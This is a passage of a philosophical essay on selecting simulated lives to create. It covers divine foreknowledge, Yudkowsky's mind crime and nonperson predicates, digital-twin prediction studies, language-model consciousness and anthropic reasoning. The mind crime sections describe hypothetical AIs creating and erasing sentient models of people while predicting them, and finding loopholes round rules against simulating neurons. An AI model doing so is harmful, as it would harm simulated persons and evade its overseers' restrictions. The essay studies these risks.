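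The simulator could make lives both better and easier to predict by removing fatal accidents, serious diseases and poverty from the simulated world. Fewer lives would then be ruined by a single event that the model leaves out. A simulator who took this far enough might be able to guarantee how a life turns out instead of forecasting it.

### Proving that a design never goes below zero

Here is a very simple design. Let w be a person's welfare at the end of a day, where zero is neutral and negative numbers are bad. Everyone starts at 8. The program works out the next day's welfare like this:

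w tomorrow = ½ × w today + k

The number k depends on everything that happens tomorrow, including the weather, the person's work and any arguments they have, but the program always keeps it between 0 and 5.

We can prove that nobody's welfare ever falls below zero. It starts at 8, and each day's welfare is half the previous day's plus k, which is never negative. So if welfare is zero or more on one day, it is also zero or more on the next, and therefore on every day the program runs.

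This is a proof by induction, and it covers every life the program could produce, however long. We found it without running the program or knowing anything about the weather or the arguments. Rice's theorem allows this because it only rules out a method that works for all programs, and the designer can choose a program for which the proof is easy.

Such proofs are possible even for a system that can carry out any computation, such as Rule 110. For example, we can prove that Rule 110 never produces 01010. The middle 0 would have to come from 111, 100 or 000. If it came from 000, the cell to its left would come from 100 or 000, which both produce a 0 where the sequence needs a 1. The other two cases also lead to a contradiction within two cells.

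The proof about w helps the designer choose a design that guarantees no life will contain anything terrible, but it can't pick out the lives with a high total or a good ending. Someone whose k is 0 every day will have a welfare of 8, then 4, 2, 1 and so on, approaching zero. That person never suffers but has almost nothing to live for. The designer could raise the minimum welfare to 2 by never letting k fall below 1. The same argument applies, because half of 2, plus 1, is 2.

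A higher floor excludes more lives. This design would rule out Clara, who had a miserable childhood and a happy old age, and anyone who was ever grief-stricken for a week, even if the rest of their life was wonderful. A simulator who thinks that some valuable things, such as loving a person who might die, require bad days will see this as a serious drawback.

A bigger problem is that the proof is about a variable called w, which is labeled welfare but may not measure it. If a simulated woman's pain depends on what billions of simulated neurons are doing, w could stay above zero while she was in severe pain. The simulator would need to know which computations produce bad feelings and prove that the design never performs them.

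Testing the connection by giving simulated people painful experiences and seeing whether w falls would create the suffering that the proof was supposed to prevent. The simulator could instead use existing data from real people, such as brain scans from patients who described their pain at the time. This would be reasonably good evidence about minds that work like ours. But the simulator most needs evidence about minds that can never feel worse than neutral, and the data would be weakest there because those minds differ from ours in their capacity to suffer.

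### A God who knows in advance

A simulator who simply knew how each life would go wouldn't need forecasts or proofs. The sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina thought God has this kind of knowledge. In Molina's account, God knows what every possible person would freely do in every situation they could be in. Molina called this middle knowledge because it comes between God's knowledge of everything that could happen and his knowledge of everything that will happen given what he has decided to create. God has middle knowledge logically prior to deciding whom to create, so he can use it in that decision.

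Followers of Molina often cite a story from the First Book of Samuel. David is hiding from King Saul in the town of Keilah. He asks God whether Saul will come for him and whether the townspeople will hand him over, and God answers yes to both. David leaves, so neither happens. He has learned what would have happened if he had stayed, without anyone having to live through it.

A God with middle knowledge could select people by how they would turn out. In *Evil and Omnipotence* (1955), the philosopher J. L. Mackie asks why God didn't create only people who would always freely choose the good. He argues that if someone can freely choose well once without contradiction, they can do so every time. He concludes that God had a third option besides making robots or making people who sometimes do wrong.

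Alvin Plantinga replied in the 1970s that there are possible worlds that even an omnipotent God can't bring about. Suppose a politician named Curley would accept a certain bribe if offered it, although he would be free to refuse. There is a possible world in which he gets the offer and freely refuses it. But God can't create that world by arranging the offer and leaving the choice to Curley, because Curley would accept. If God made him refuse, he wouldn't be refusing freely.

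God could put Curley in some other situation, but perhaps Curley would do at least one thing wrong in every situation where he was free to make serious moral choices. Plantinga calls this condition transworld depravity, and argues that everyone God could have created might suffer from it. In that case, God couldn't have created people with this kind of freedom who never did wrong.

Plantinga claims only that this is possible, which is all he needs to show that God's existence doesn't contradict the existence of evil. Believing that it is true is much harder, because if God could choose from endlessly many possible people, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for every one of them to go wrong. In *The Miracle of Theism* (1982), Mackie objects that an omnipotent God shouldn't have to put up with such facts about people who don't yet exist.

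The eight-state mind, whose only painless lives alternate between 000 and 001, can illustrate Plantinga's reply. If we change one entry in the rule so that 000 leads to 010, all eight starting states eventually lead to pain. A simulator with perfect foreknowledge would then learn only that nobody was worth creating. But the simulator could change the rule back. Plantinga's God can't do the equivalent, because Plantinga thinks a choice is free only if nothing outside the person determines it. If simulated people can be free even though their rules and starting states determine what they do, the simulator still faces Mackie's question and can't use Plantinga's reply to answer it.

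Critics of Molina also ask what makes it true that Curley would accept the bribe, if nobody ever offers it to him and nothing determines his choice. A deterministic simulation doesn't have this problem, but the simulator still can't simply know how an unrun life would go. If the simulation contains real randomness, there may be nothing to know except the odds, since the same starting state could lead to a good life in one run and a bad one in another.

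Kochanski makes a similar point in *On Not Simulating a Universe* with two 80-digit numbers that he generated by tossing coins. Almost certainly, nobody had added them before he did in 2004, but their sum had always been the same. In his view, the ten-millionth step of a program is likewise fixed whether or not anyone runs it, but in general we can find out what it is only by going through all ten million steps. Unlike Molina's God, a simulator has to do the addition to know the sum. Kochanski suggests that someone who wanted a universe with life could simulate a few billion years, look for life and, if there was none, change the rules slightly and try again. The failed attempts don't trouble him, because he argues that running a simulation makes no difference to anyone inside it.

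## When a model of a person is itself a person

A model that describes a woman by twenty numbers will make mistakes. Each added detail should improve the forecast, whether it is her memories, her moods from hour to hour, or the way a remark at breakfast still hurts her at lunch. At some point, though, the model may be so detailed that the remark actually hurts someone, and whoever ran the simulation will have created a person just to predict how a life would go.

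### How accuracy might create someone

Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* (2008) raised this problem for an AI that has no reason to create anybody and only needs to predict the people around it. He starts with early astronomers, who predicted the planets' movements with combinations of circles that didn't look much like the solar system. Later models used gravity and were so accurate that astronomers found Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. These models follow a simplified Uranus from one moment to the next, so they predict the planets partly by resembling them.

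An AI that kept improving its predictions of people might likewise end up with models that resemble people. It would have to model what people do, say and want, and why they talk about having experiences. If someone asked a very accurate model of Yudkowsky whether it was conscious, it would answer that it was Eliezer Yudkowsky and seemed to have experiences, for much the same reason he would. He thinks the most accurate model of a human may well be detailed enough to be a person. He considers it likely, though not certain, that a sufficiently powerful AI would create such people automatically if it modeled humans as accurately as it could.

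A model of someone could be a person without being the person it models. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an online encyclopedia article, uses the example of a man called Fred. A model of Fred that leaves out his taste in music and most of his schooldays might still predict whether he will accept a job. If that model were a person, that person would have gaps in their past and might not even count as human. So showing that the model isn't Fred doesn't rule out that it is someone else.

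Yudkowsky asks how anyone could know that an AI clever enough to create a sentient model of a person will also be clever enough to avoid doing so. If minds much simpler than ours can be sentient, a fairly limited AI might create one while still trying to understand its programmers.

Another reply is that a good model contains probabilities and abstractions, whereas a person has particular thoughts. Yudkowsky answers that an abstraction is still part of the computation, and that the whole system might be sentient anyway. Arbital gives the reply more weight, accepting that an efficient model might handle a range of possible Freds at once without computing an exact one. To predict what Fred drinks at breakfast, the model may need only "70% coffee, 30% tea." But to predict whether he will leave his wife, it may have to work through his reasons for going and staying, and even an approximate version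 of that reasoning could involve somebody agonizing over the decision.

### Mind crime

Bostrom suggested the term "mind crime" for cases like this, and an AI could commit it while treating everyone outside well. Arbital counts death as well as suffering, on the grounds that stopping and erasing a conscious program is murder. (Storing the program might avoid that charge, but it wouldn't undo any suffering.)

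Models of humans are the most obvious source, and they could turn up in ordinary tasks. To follow the instructions on a toaster oven, it helps to work out what the writer meant, which involves modeling the writer. An AI might also model alien civilizations, for example because it assigns some probability to being in a simulation run by aliens. And it might model itself: an AI that isn't conscious could consider redesigns of itself that would be conscious, creating and erasing huge numbers of them while choosing one. Arbital adds that some component of an AI, such as the part that allocates memory, might work best with a model of itself and might be conscious as a result. Such a component might be unable to feel pain, so it could die without ever having suffered.

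There could be far more victims than people the AI is trying to predict. Algorithms called particle filters track an uncertain situation by running many guesses about it side by side. When new evidence arrives, the program drops the guesses that fit it badly and copies the ones that fit well. Today the guesses are about things like the position of a robot. But if a future program tracked Fred with 1,000 detailed versions of him and replaced half of them every day, it would discard 182,500 versions in a year.

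This is a kind of outcome selection based on accuracy instead of happiness. If the real Fred is miserable, the program will discard the happy versions and copy the miserable ones.

*Nonperson Predicates* treats personhood as all or nothing, but a commenter on it thinks personhood comes in degrees. If so, a single rough model would be less worrying, but a large number of them might still be a concern. If each model mattered a billionth as much as a person, a trillion of them would matter as much as 1,000 people.

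*Computation Hazards*, a 2012 LessWrong post, treats mind crime as one kind of computation hazard, which it defines as a large negative consequence that could arise merely from doing a vast amount of computation. In one example, someone asks a program what an engineer will do if he gets a certain contract. The easiest way to answer may be to simulate the engineer's mind, and the simulated engineer will probably die when the program answers.

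The post's author also worries about programs that run enormous numbers of algorithms but aren't designed to model people. The extreme case is Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that tests every possible program as an explanation of the evidence. A commenter objects that a computer working through all programs would never get beyond tiny ones, even if it used all the matter and energy in the solar system. This seems right, and the author agrees that the case is mainly of philosophical interest. The danger comes from programs whose task leads them to search for good models of people.

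### Searching for the best life

Forecasting one life is much safer than searching for the best one. If a program forecasts the life Fred will actually lead, and the forecast is detailed enough to be a person, then two people live roughly that life instead of one. This is bad if the life is bad, but the harm is limited, and there may be none if the life is happy.

Now suppose the program has to find the best life for Fred, and his life depends on ten yes-or-no decisions, which makes 1,024 possible lives. To be sure of choosing the best, the program may have to model all of them, including the ones where he marries someone cruel or starts drinking. With a single forecast, the suffering in the model roughly matches the suffering in the world, but a search can produce a great deal of suffering even if it always finds a happy life.

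Many of the lives share their early years, and the program can compute each shared stretch just once. If each decision begins a new stretch of Fred's life, the search requires 2,046 stretches instead of 10,240, while a single forecast requires ten. If the program also considers 100 versions of Fred to cover uncertainty about what he is like, each of these numbers is 100 times larger.

A simulator could reduce the harm by doing most of the search with a model too rough to be a person. The simulator might use the rough model to reject 1,000 of the lives, then compare the remaining 24 with a detailed model. The detailed search would involve fewer people, and most of them would have fairly good lives if the rough model was at all accurate. This method might miss the best life, but a simulator who only wants Fred's life to go well doesn't need the best one.

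### A test that never clears a person

The rough model helps only if the simulator knows that the model isn't a person. Yudkowsky proposes a nonperson predicate, a test that a computer can apply to a program before running it. The test returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know".

The test may return "don't know" for any number of harmless programs, but it must never clear a person. Suppose 10 programs in a batch of 100 are people. A test that clears 30 of the 90 harmless programs and returns "don't know" for everything else meets the requirement, even though it fails to clear 60 programs that would have been fine to run, but a test that gives the right answer for 99 programs and clears one person doesn't meet it.

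Yudkowsky points out that we could have several such tests and run a program if any one of them cleared it. This would let us clear more programs, but mistakes would also add up. If ten tests each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly clearing a particular person, the chance that at least one did so would be almost 10%.

It is easy to design a test that never clears a person, because it can return "don't know" for every program. It is harder to design one that also clears useful programs. *Computation Hazards* suggests that we can safely clear a program that squares the numbers from 1 to 100, or one that soon starts repeating itself. The second rule would clear the eight-state mind, but not a detailed model of a human brain, and probably not any model that could forecast a human life in detail.

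We also can't declare whole categories of useful programs safe. Arbital notes that even in a program that calculates the effects of gravity, a sufficiently enormous system of moving bodies could encode a computer, which could encode a person. An AI under pressure to predict people accurately might find such loopholes without anyone intending it to. If we forbid it to simulate neurons, for example, the next most accurate method might be to simulate small groups of neurons, and that simulation could be just as conscious.

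The test must also avoid running the program it is judging, because if the program is a person, running it would create that person before the test gave an answer. A commenter on *Mindcrime* adds that a complicated test might create a person even without running the program, and that this person might be different from anyone the program would have created. We can't use the test to check its own safety, because we would first have to check that doing so is safe, and so on. We could stop this regress by proving on paper that a simple test is harmless, but a simple test will probably clear only simple programs.

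Yudkowsky thinks an AI would need a way to avoid simulating people before it could safely learn which computations people would object to. To predict what philosophers would conclude about consciousness after a thousand years of thought, for example, it might have to simulate the philosophers. In the comments on Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replies that a crude understanding of what people object to would prevent the worst cases. He says an AI would soon realize that Yudkowsky would object to being literally simulated, and it could ask about doubtful cases or avoid them. Yudkowsky answers that an AI could read a great deal of his writing and still not know how to apply it to computer programs. He also worries that a definition of personhood that misses a few people would steer the AI towards simulating those people, because they would make the best models the definition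 still allowed.

Christiano's approach seems more promising for a simulator choosing which lives to create than for an AI that has to predict people who already exist. The simulator can be cautious, rejecting any candidate whose life is hard to forecast safely and choosing a different one.

### Accuracy without a person

Yudkowsky's argument is about the most accurate possible model, and it is weaker for models that are merely good. If Fred has had coffee every morning for twenty years, a one-line program can predict almost perfectly whether he will have it tomorrow. High accuracy on one question therefore tells us very little about how much of Fred a model contains. The argument is stronger if the model must also predict what Fred would say to a dying friend, how he would react to a new kind of joke, and thousands of other things that nobody has seen him do.

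Even then, the model might differ internally from Fred. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* accepts that a device that reproduces only a mind's outward behavior may lack the internal mechanism that consciousness depends on. The maker of a giant lookup table would have to simulate the mind first. Language models provide some evidence about whether every such device requires this, since they learn to continue text without simulating anybody's neurons.

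### Digital twins

A digital twin, in this research, is a language model given information about one real person and used to predict how that person would answer new questions. Park and colleagues (2024) made twins of over 1,000 people from the transcripts of two-hour interviews. The twins' relative accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, was 85%. This figure is the twins' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers, so their raw accuracy was lower. If people gave the same answer 80% of the time when asked again, a twin that matched them 68% of the time would score 85%.

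A later dataset, Twin-2K-500, covers 2,058 Americans. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the questions included 19 personality tests, 11 cognitive measures and a pricing study. It also reports that twins built from the answers were about 72% accurate, or 88% relative to how consistently people answered the questions themselves.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested these twins much more thoroughly in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the original participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share a news article. The twins answered the same new questions, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and each person's answers to over 500 earlier questions. Peng and colleagues then compared the twins with versions of the model that were given less information.

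| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age and income | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Nothing, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answers were to the person's. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one sixth of the scale and scores 0.833. By this measure, twins given the 500 answers were hardly more accurate than twins given the 14 facts, and only slightly more accurate than twins given nothing about the person.

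Correlation measures how well the twins' answers track differences between people, and the extra information did improve it. Peng and colleagues illustrate how correlation differs from accuracy with two people whose real answers are 2 and 4. A model that guesses 3 for both and a model that guesses 3 and 5 are both off by one each time, but only the second correctly predicts whose answer is higher.

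A simulator choosing between lives needs to know which will be better, so the correlation between forecasts and outcomes matters more. If that correlation were low, at 0.2, and both forecasts and outcomes followed a bell curve, the fifth of lives with the best forecasts would turn out 0.28 standard deviations better, on average, than all the lives together. With perfect forecasts, the difference would be 1.4 standard deviations.

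The twins were also too similar to one another. Their answers varied less than people's did for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer on average to the answers of the model given no information about those people than to the people's own. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with personality questionnaires. The models it tested often gave answers close to an average person's. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but still a limited one. The paper warns that a low average error doesn't show that a model has captured an individual. In the batch with 200 good lives and 800 bad ones, for instance, a program that predicted a bad life for everyone would be right 80% of the time but wouldn't help the simulator choose anybody.

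### Centaur

The strongest evidence that a language model can predict human behavior comes from more controlled experiments. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) presents a model of human cognition made by training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on data from psychology experiments, covering about 60,000 people, 160 tasks and over 10 million trials. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a comment on it, acknowledges that the model outperformed the best specialized model of every task, but argues that it leads towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition" rather than a theory of the mind.

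This is a criticism, but a model of behavior without cognition would suit our simulator, because it could forecast what people would do without containing anyone. It would be more worrying if Centaur predicts people well because it has come to work like them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which is critical of Centaur, says the model's creators take its success as a sign of some alignment with the mechanisms of human cognition, and notes that its internal representations seem to have become more aligned with human behavior during training. If that happened because accurate prediction requires similar mechanisms, it would support Yudkowsky's argument. The similarity could also be fairly superficial, since two systems that give the same answers often need to track some of the same information.

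Centaur's success doesn't seem to carry over easily to individuals in new situations. When Peng and colleagues used it to build digital twins, it did worse than GPT-4.1. They suggest that the older Llama model underlying Centaur or the way they formatted the questions could explain this.

### From answers to a whole life

These studies show that it is possible to predict some things about people without simulating a brain. They don't show that it is possible to forecast whole lives accurately this way, and there are several reasons to expect that to be harder.

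The participants in Twin-2K-500 had already lived for decades, and spent an average of 145 minutes answering questions about themselves. The simulator's candidates are newborns, so to collect 500 answers from one of them at age thirty, the simulator would have to run thirty years of the life it was trying to forecast.

The twins were also less reliable in unfamiliar situations. People tend to stick with a preselected option, and the twins showed this "default effect" strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model's training data described the classic experiment. A simulated world unlike ours would contain many situations that nobody has written about.

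Questionnaire answers are also an imperfect measure of welfare. The twins did worse on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable, and seemed to choose that answer too often. If Fred is lonely and ashamed of it, his twin may say that he has plenty of friends. And since models tend to stay close to the average, they may be especially bad at identifying people whose lives are terrible, the people the simulator most needs to identify.

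The technology will probably improve. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which didn't do better overall, but models have become much more capable since. Better twins would be a harder test of Yudkowsky's argument, since it is hardly surprising that a program with a correlation of 0.2 can work without containing a person.

### Whether a character in a language model could be conscious

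A digital twin is a character that a language model plays, so people could worry about the twin itself even if nobody has simulated a brain. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) introduced this way of talking so that we could say chatbots "know" and "think" without attributing to them human characteristics they lack. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) adds that many characters are compatible with what the model has said so far at any point in a conversation, so it isn't playing a single definite one. The user can also go back and continue the conversation in a different direction.

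A simulated character can be convincing without there being a person behind it. But *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) allows that the difference between playing a role and really having desires might shrink if a character had a longer life and a lasting memory. A character used to forecast a whole life would presumably need both.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *AI Consciousness* (2025), expects millions of people to attribute human-like consciousness to chatbots by mistake. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) discusses his argument that the lasting companion a user seems to be talking to is an illusion. A data center in Vancouver might produce the first reply, one in Virginia the second and one in Texas the third. Only a written record of the conversation connects the replies, and Birch doesn't think that makes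 them the thoughts of one continuing mind. He doesn't rule out consciousness in AI, but thinks that if it exists it will be profoundly alien, perhaps arising briefly each time the model produces text.

Keeling and Street reply to Birch that the character's mind emerges in the conversation between the user and whichever copies of the model are producing the replies, rather than inside any one copy. They compare the character to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that a series of different men take over. If a user tells a character off for being condescending and it is more apologetic from then on, an earlier state of the character has affected a later one, even if the two replies came from copies in different cities.

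Keeling and Street's positive argument relies on Daniel Dennett's idea that minds are "real patterns". In the Game of Life, a glider is a small shape that moves across the grid, and you can predict the grid much more easily by thinking in terms of gliders than by following every cell. Similarly, they argue, users can predict a chatbot far more easily by attributing beliefs and desires to its character than by studying the computation. This distinguishes the character from Wilson, the volleyball a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If the castaway's brother arrived, the two men would have no reason to agree about what Wilson was thinking, whereas two users can check their guesses about a character against what it says next.

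We also predict Dungeons & Dragons characters by attributing beliefs and desires to them, so the argument needs one more step. Keeling and Street think those characters have no minds of their own because the players' minds explain everything the characters do. They argue that a chatbot has no such player, because the underlying model has no unified psychology apart from the characters it produces.

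Most of this is about whether characters have beliefs and desires. Keeling and Street leave open whether characters are conscious, and they don't count every character as having a mind. Characters that a model could play but hasn't are only potential minds, and a character created by the instruction "You are a pirate" may be too simple to need a psychological explanation. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested may also be too simple, since much of their behavior amounts to giving the model's usual answer, adjusted for age, income and politics.

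*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) argues, more skeptically, that the word "I" in a chatbot's reply can refer to a character or a program without there being anyone who feels anything. People's writing about their pain gets its force from real pain, but a model that has learned from that writing can produce the same words without feeling any. The paper also reports the philosopher Simon's view that even if a language model were conscious, its experiences would belong to the hidden computation and not automatically to the character.

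That possibility is a problem for outcome selection, because how well a character's life went would not show how the computation producing it fared. The simulator could choose a character whose life story was full of friendship and success, and the computation that produced the story might be suffering, or might feel nothing at all. The same would be true of a tragic story.

Because what a character says is such poor evidence, some researchers look at how the models work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that several theories of consciousness require information to flow in loops, which doesn't happen while a standard language model computes a single step. Another theory requires a limited workspace that shares information with the rest of the system. Recent research has found a small part of a language model's internal state that seems to act as this kind of bottleneck, though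 the case for one used to look weak. Chalmers put the chance that the language models of the time were conscious below 10%, and considerably higher for more elaborate successors. Chandaria and colleagues get figures for current models from below 1% to roughly 80%, depending on which theories they favor and how they interpret the evidence. They warn that this range only shows how sensitive the answer is to such assumptions.

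Digital twins that run on the same model in the same way are presumably either all conscious or all not. A 1% probability of consciousness would then mean a 1% chance that all of them were conscious, not that one in every hundred was. A simulator who used a million of them would be taking a small risk of a very large harm.

It isn't clear how to count them either. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we are talking to virtual beings, each tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to the model or the hardware. He calls them "quasi-agents", with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. If experiences belonged to these beings, a simulator who asked one model to play all 1,000 candidates in separate conversations would have 1,000 subjects to worry about. If they belonged to the model, there might be only one subject, which had lived all 1,000 lives.

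## What a simulated mind could infer about its own future

Suppose a simulated girl called Dora knows that the simulator lets minds exist only if their lives turn out well. She could reason that since she is conscious, she must exist, and therefore her life will turn out well.

From this, she would know before her first parachute jump that no accident was about to ruin her life, and on her wedding day that her marriage would not ruin it either. She would therefore have learned something about the parachute's stitching and her husband's character just by noticing that she was awake.

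If the simulator selects before a life begins, a simulated mind can make an ordinary inference about its future from its own existence, because it exists as a result of a forecast. A woman whose parents chose her embryo by screening for a disease can infer in the same way that she probably doesn't have it. Of the 230 people the forecasting model let through, 190 had good lives and 40 had bad ones, so each of them would have about an 83% chance of a good life, compared with 20% for the candidates as a whole.

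But if the simulator finds out by computing the life, Dora's argument needs something much odder. Imagine two candidates whose first forty years are identical down to the last neuron. Then a truck from a distant town kills one woman's husband and just misses the other's, and only the second life turns out well. For the argument to work, a toothache at the age of ten must have hurt the second girl but not the first, although the computer did exactly the same thing both times and the truck wouldn't set off for another thirty years. Hardly any theory of consciousness allows this. (Aaronson's idea that consciousness may depend on whether anyone ever reverses the process is an exception.)

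So the girls whose lives turn out badly are conscious too. All 1,000 candidates could make Dora's argument during their trials, and if 800 of them have bad lives, those 800 would be wrong.

Dora could also look for evidence in other people's lives. If the simulator applied the rule to everyone in her world, she would never meet a conscious person whose life had already gone badly. We seem to meet such people, so no rule of this kind seems to protect everyone in our world.

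### Counting the runs

Dora may still have some reason for optimism if the simulator runs the good lives again. An observer-moment is a brief stretch of one being's experience, such as the minute on her tenth birthday when Dora first wonders about all this. Suppose each of the 1,000 lives contains one such moment and they all feel alike. After the trials, the simulator runs each of the 200 good lives K more times. The share of these early moments that belong to good lives is then

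(200 + 200K) / (1,000 + 200K)

| Extra runs of each good life (K) | Early moments in good lives | Early moments in bad lives | Share in good lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| 1 | 400 | 800 | 33% |
| 3 | 800 | 800 | 50% |
| 20 | 4,200 | 800 | 84% |
| 395 | 79,200 | 800 | 99% |

The share never reaches 100%, because the extra runs don't remove the 800 bad trials. With K = 20, Dora can be about as confident as someone the forecasting model approved, but 800 people will have relied on the same reasoning and been wrong, compared with 40 under the forecasting model.

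Dora's age matters if the simulator stops bad lives early. Suppose it stops each bad life a quarter of the way through and never repeats the good ones. The 200 good lives and the 800 bad lives then contain 800 quarters each, so half of all moments, counted across all ages, belong to good lives. But Dora knows that she is ten, and at that age, before any lives are stopped, only 20% of the lives are good. Once she is past the first quarter, she can be sure that her life was judged good, provided the simulator never makes mistakes.

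The table is based on the assumption that Dora should reason as if she had been drawn at random from these moments. Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, discusses a similar principle, the Self-Sampling Assumption, under which you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some suitable group. The principle is a rule for setting probabilities, not a claim that anyone really draws lots. It still applies when you know a lot about yourself, just as a ball drawn at random from an urn is still a random draw after you have read its number.

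*Not Even Evidence*, a forum post about a simulated mind that copies itself into several probes, rejects this kind of reasoning. It argues that the only group you can justifiably use is "exactly you", since a wider one requires information you don't have. On that view, counting gives Dora no reason to change what she already believed about her life.

The table also counts every run separately. If identical runs count once, there are 200 good lives and 800 bad ones however often the simulator repeats the good ones, so the share stays at 20%. (Whether a repeated life adds any value is a separate question.) Counting identical runs once makes the answer oddly sensitive to trivial details. With K = 20, moving one faint star in each rerun so that no two were identical would raise Dora's chance of a good life from 20% to 84%.

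The simulator and Dora can disagree without either of them making a mistake. A simulator who picks one of the 1,000 starting states at random gives it a 20% chance of leading to a good life, while Dora, inside the simulation, puts the chance at 84%. Bostrom considers a coin toss that decides how many people come into existence, and shows that for a wide range of cases such disagreements never produce a bet that both sides expect to win. The same is true here. If the simulator has to bet with every run of the chosen life, it pays 21 winners if the life is good and collects from one loser if it is bad. The simulator's fair odds on a good life are therefore 0.2 × 21 to 0.8 × 1, or 84 to 16, the same as Dora's.

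Now suppose Dora doesn't know K, and thinks 0 and 20 equally likely. Girls like her would exist either way, so under the Self-Sampling Assumption her existence doesn't favor either number, and her chance of a good life is the average of 20% and 84%, or 52%. Under the rival Self-Indication Assumption, her existence is evidence that many observers exist. There are 5,000 runs of these lives if K is 20 and only 1,000 if it is 0, so 20 becomes five times as likely as 0, and her chance rises to 73%.

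Bostrom rejects the Self-Indication Assumption because of a case he calls the Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists are about to do an experiment to decide between two equally plausible theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher tells them not to bother, since the theory with more observers is a trillion times more likely. Dora could be just as presumptuous. If she thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that the simulator repeats each good life a trillion times, and otherwise expected no repeats, the assumption would make her favor the trillion repeats by 200,000 to 1. She would then feel safe because of a wild guess, only because it involves so many people.

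In *A Stranger Priority?*, Carlsmith (2022) argues that the Self-Indication Assumption is still the better principle, and that we should consider agreeing with the philosopher in the Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment. This is more reasonable than it sounds, because the Self-Sampling Assumption also has implausible implications.

### Adam, Eve and the wounded deer

Bostrom illustrates some consequences of the Self-Sampling Assumption with three stories about Adam and Eve, who know that they are the first two people. In one, they also know that if Eve has a child, God will expel them from Eden and they will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them they can have sex without worrying about pregnancy. If Eve gets pregnant, they will have been the first two of billions of people, which would be very unlikely for a random person. If she doesn't, they will be the only people who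 ever live, so being among the first two is certain. If the chance of pregnancy would ordinarily be about a half, the Self-Sampling Assumption reduces it to less than one in a billion.

In the next story, Adam is tired of hunting. He and Eve can reliably produce a child and firmly intend to do so unless a wounded deer passes their cave. The usual chance of such a deer is one in 10,000. If it comes, Adam and Eve will be the only people who ever live. If it doesn't, there will be two billion people, and the chance that a random one of them is among the first two is one in a billion. The odds in favor of a deer are therefore about 100,000 to 1, so Adam can wait for it instead of hunting. In the third story, Adam has already shuffled a pack of cards, and Eve makes the queen of spades the top card by intending to have a child if it isn't.

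Bostrom argues that Adam and Eve don't have magical powers, though they seem to. Adam has good reason to expect a deer because his intention indicates that one will come, as a falling barometer indicates rain, but the intention doesn't cause the deer to come. If he had tried the plan, almost certainly no deer would have come. We know this because we are among the couple's descendants, but Adam can't use this argument because he doesn't know that we will exist.

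So the principle misleads Adam, but Bostrom thinks that any reasoning about probabilities will mislead people in very unusual circumstances. He gives the example of a dungeon with 90 prisoners in blue cells and 10 in red ones. If the prisoners can't see the color of their own cell, they should all bet on blue, and it would be unfair to blame the advice when 10 of them lose. Even so, he finds some of the principle's remaining implications repugnant enough to want a more general theory, in which the group you compare yourself with can vary.

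The Self-Indication Assumption removes the problem more directly, by making the hypothesis with a billion times as many people a billion times more likely. This exactly cancels the serpent's argument, so Eve's chance of pregnancy goes back to a half.

The possibility of extra people makes Adam expect that the event that would create them won't happen, but it makes Dora expect that it will. They differ because Adam knows that he came before all the extra people, while Dora can't tell whether she is in a trial or a rerun. For her, every extra run of a good life is another life that might be hers. If she learned that she was in a trial, her chance of a good life would return to 20%, however large K was.

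### Copies made only after a win

In Dora's case, the extra runs repeat the whole life. *The Anthropic Trilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2009) describes a case where the copies exist only briefly, after the good result. You are a computer program with a lottery ticket that has a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. You suspend yourself before the draw. If you win, the computer makes a trillion copies of you, wakes them for ten seconds to enjoy the news, and then merges them back into one. If you lose, it wakes you without copying you. The lottery is quantum, so on the many-worlds view some branch contains a winner.

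If every copy counts, a trillion copies, each with a weight of one in a billion, outweigh the single loser by 1,000 to 1. So you should expect to wake up a winner. Merging the copies doesn't seem to change this, since you can't feel how many copies of you are running.

Yudkowsky considers several ways out and doesn't like any of them. We could accept that people can steer themselves into lucky futures by making copies of themselves, though nobody else could ever detect it. Bostrom suggested to him that you should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. But anyone who has won after five seconds will still have won ten seconds later, so this seems to break the ordinary rules of probability. We could also deny that it means anything to expect to wake up tomorrow as yourself rather than as someone else. But then a selfish person could jump off a cliff without worrying,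 because somebody else would hit the ground, and Yudkowsky doesn't believe that.

Denying that copies count doesn't clearly help either, because each copy could see a slightly different scene and forget the difference before they merge. Yudkowsky notes that quantum branching avoids the problem, because splitting a branch divides its weight and merging branches adds their weights. He doesn't see how similar rules could apply to computers, where anyone can buy more processors.

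Bostrom's answer looks better if merging is a kind of death. Suppose that when a trillion people merge into one, each has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being the survivor. The odds of having won then fall from 1,000 to 1 in favor to one in a billion, the original chance of winning. The rules of probability still hold, because most of those who had won after five seconds no longer exist after fifteen, so they haven't become losers.

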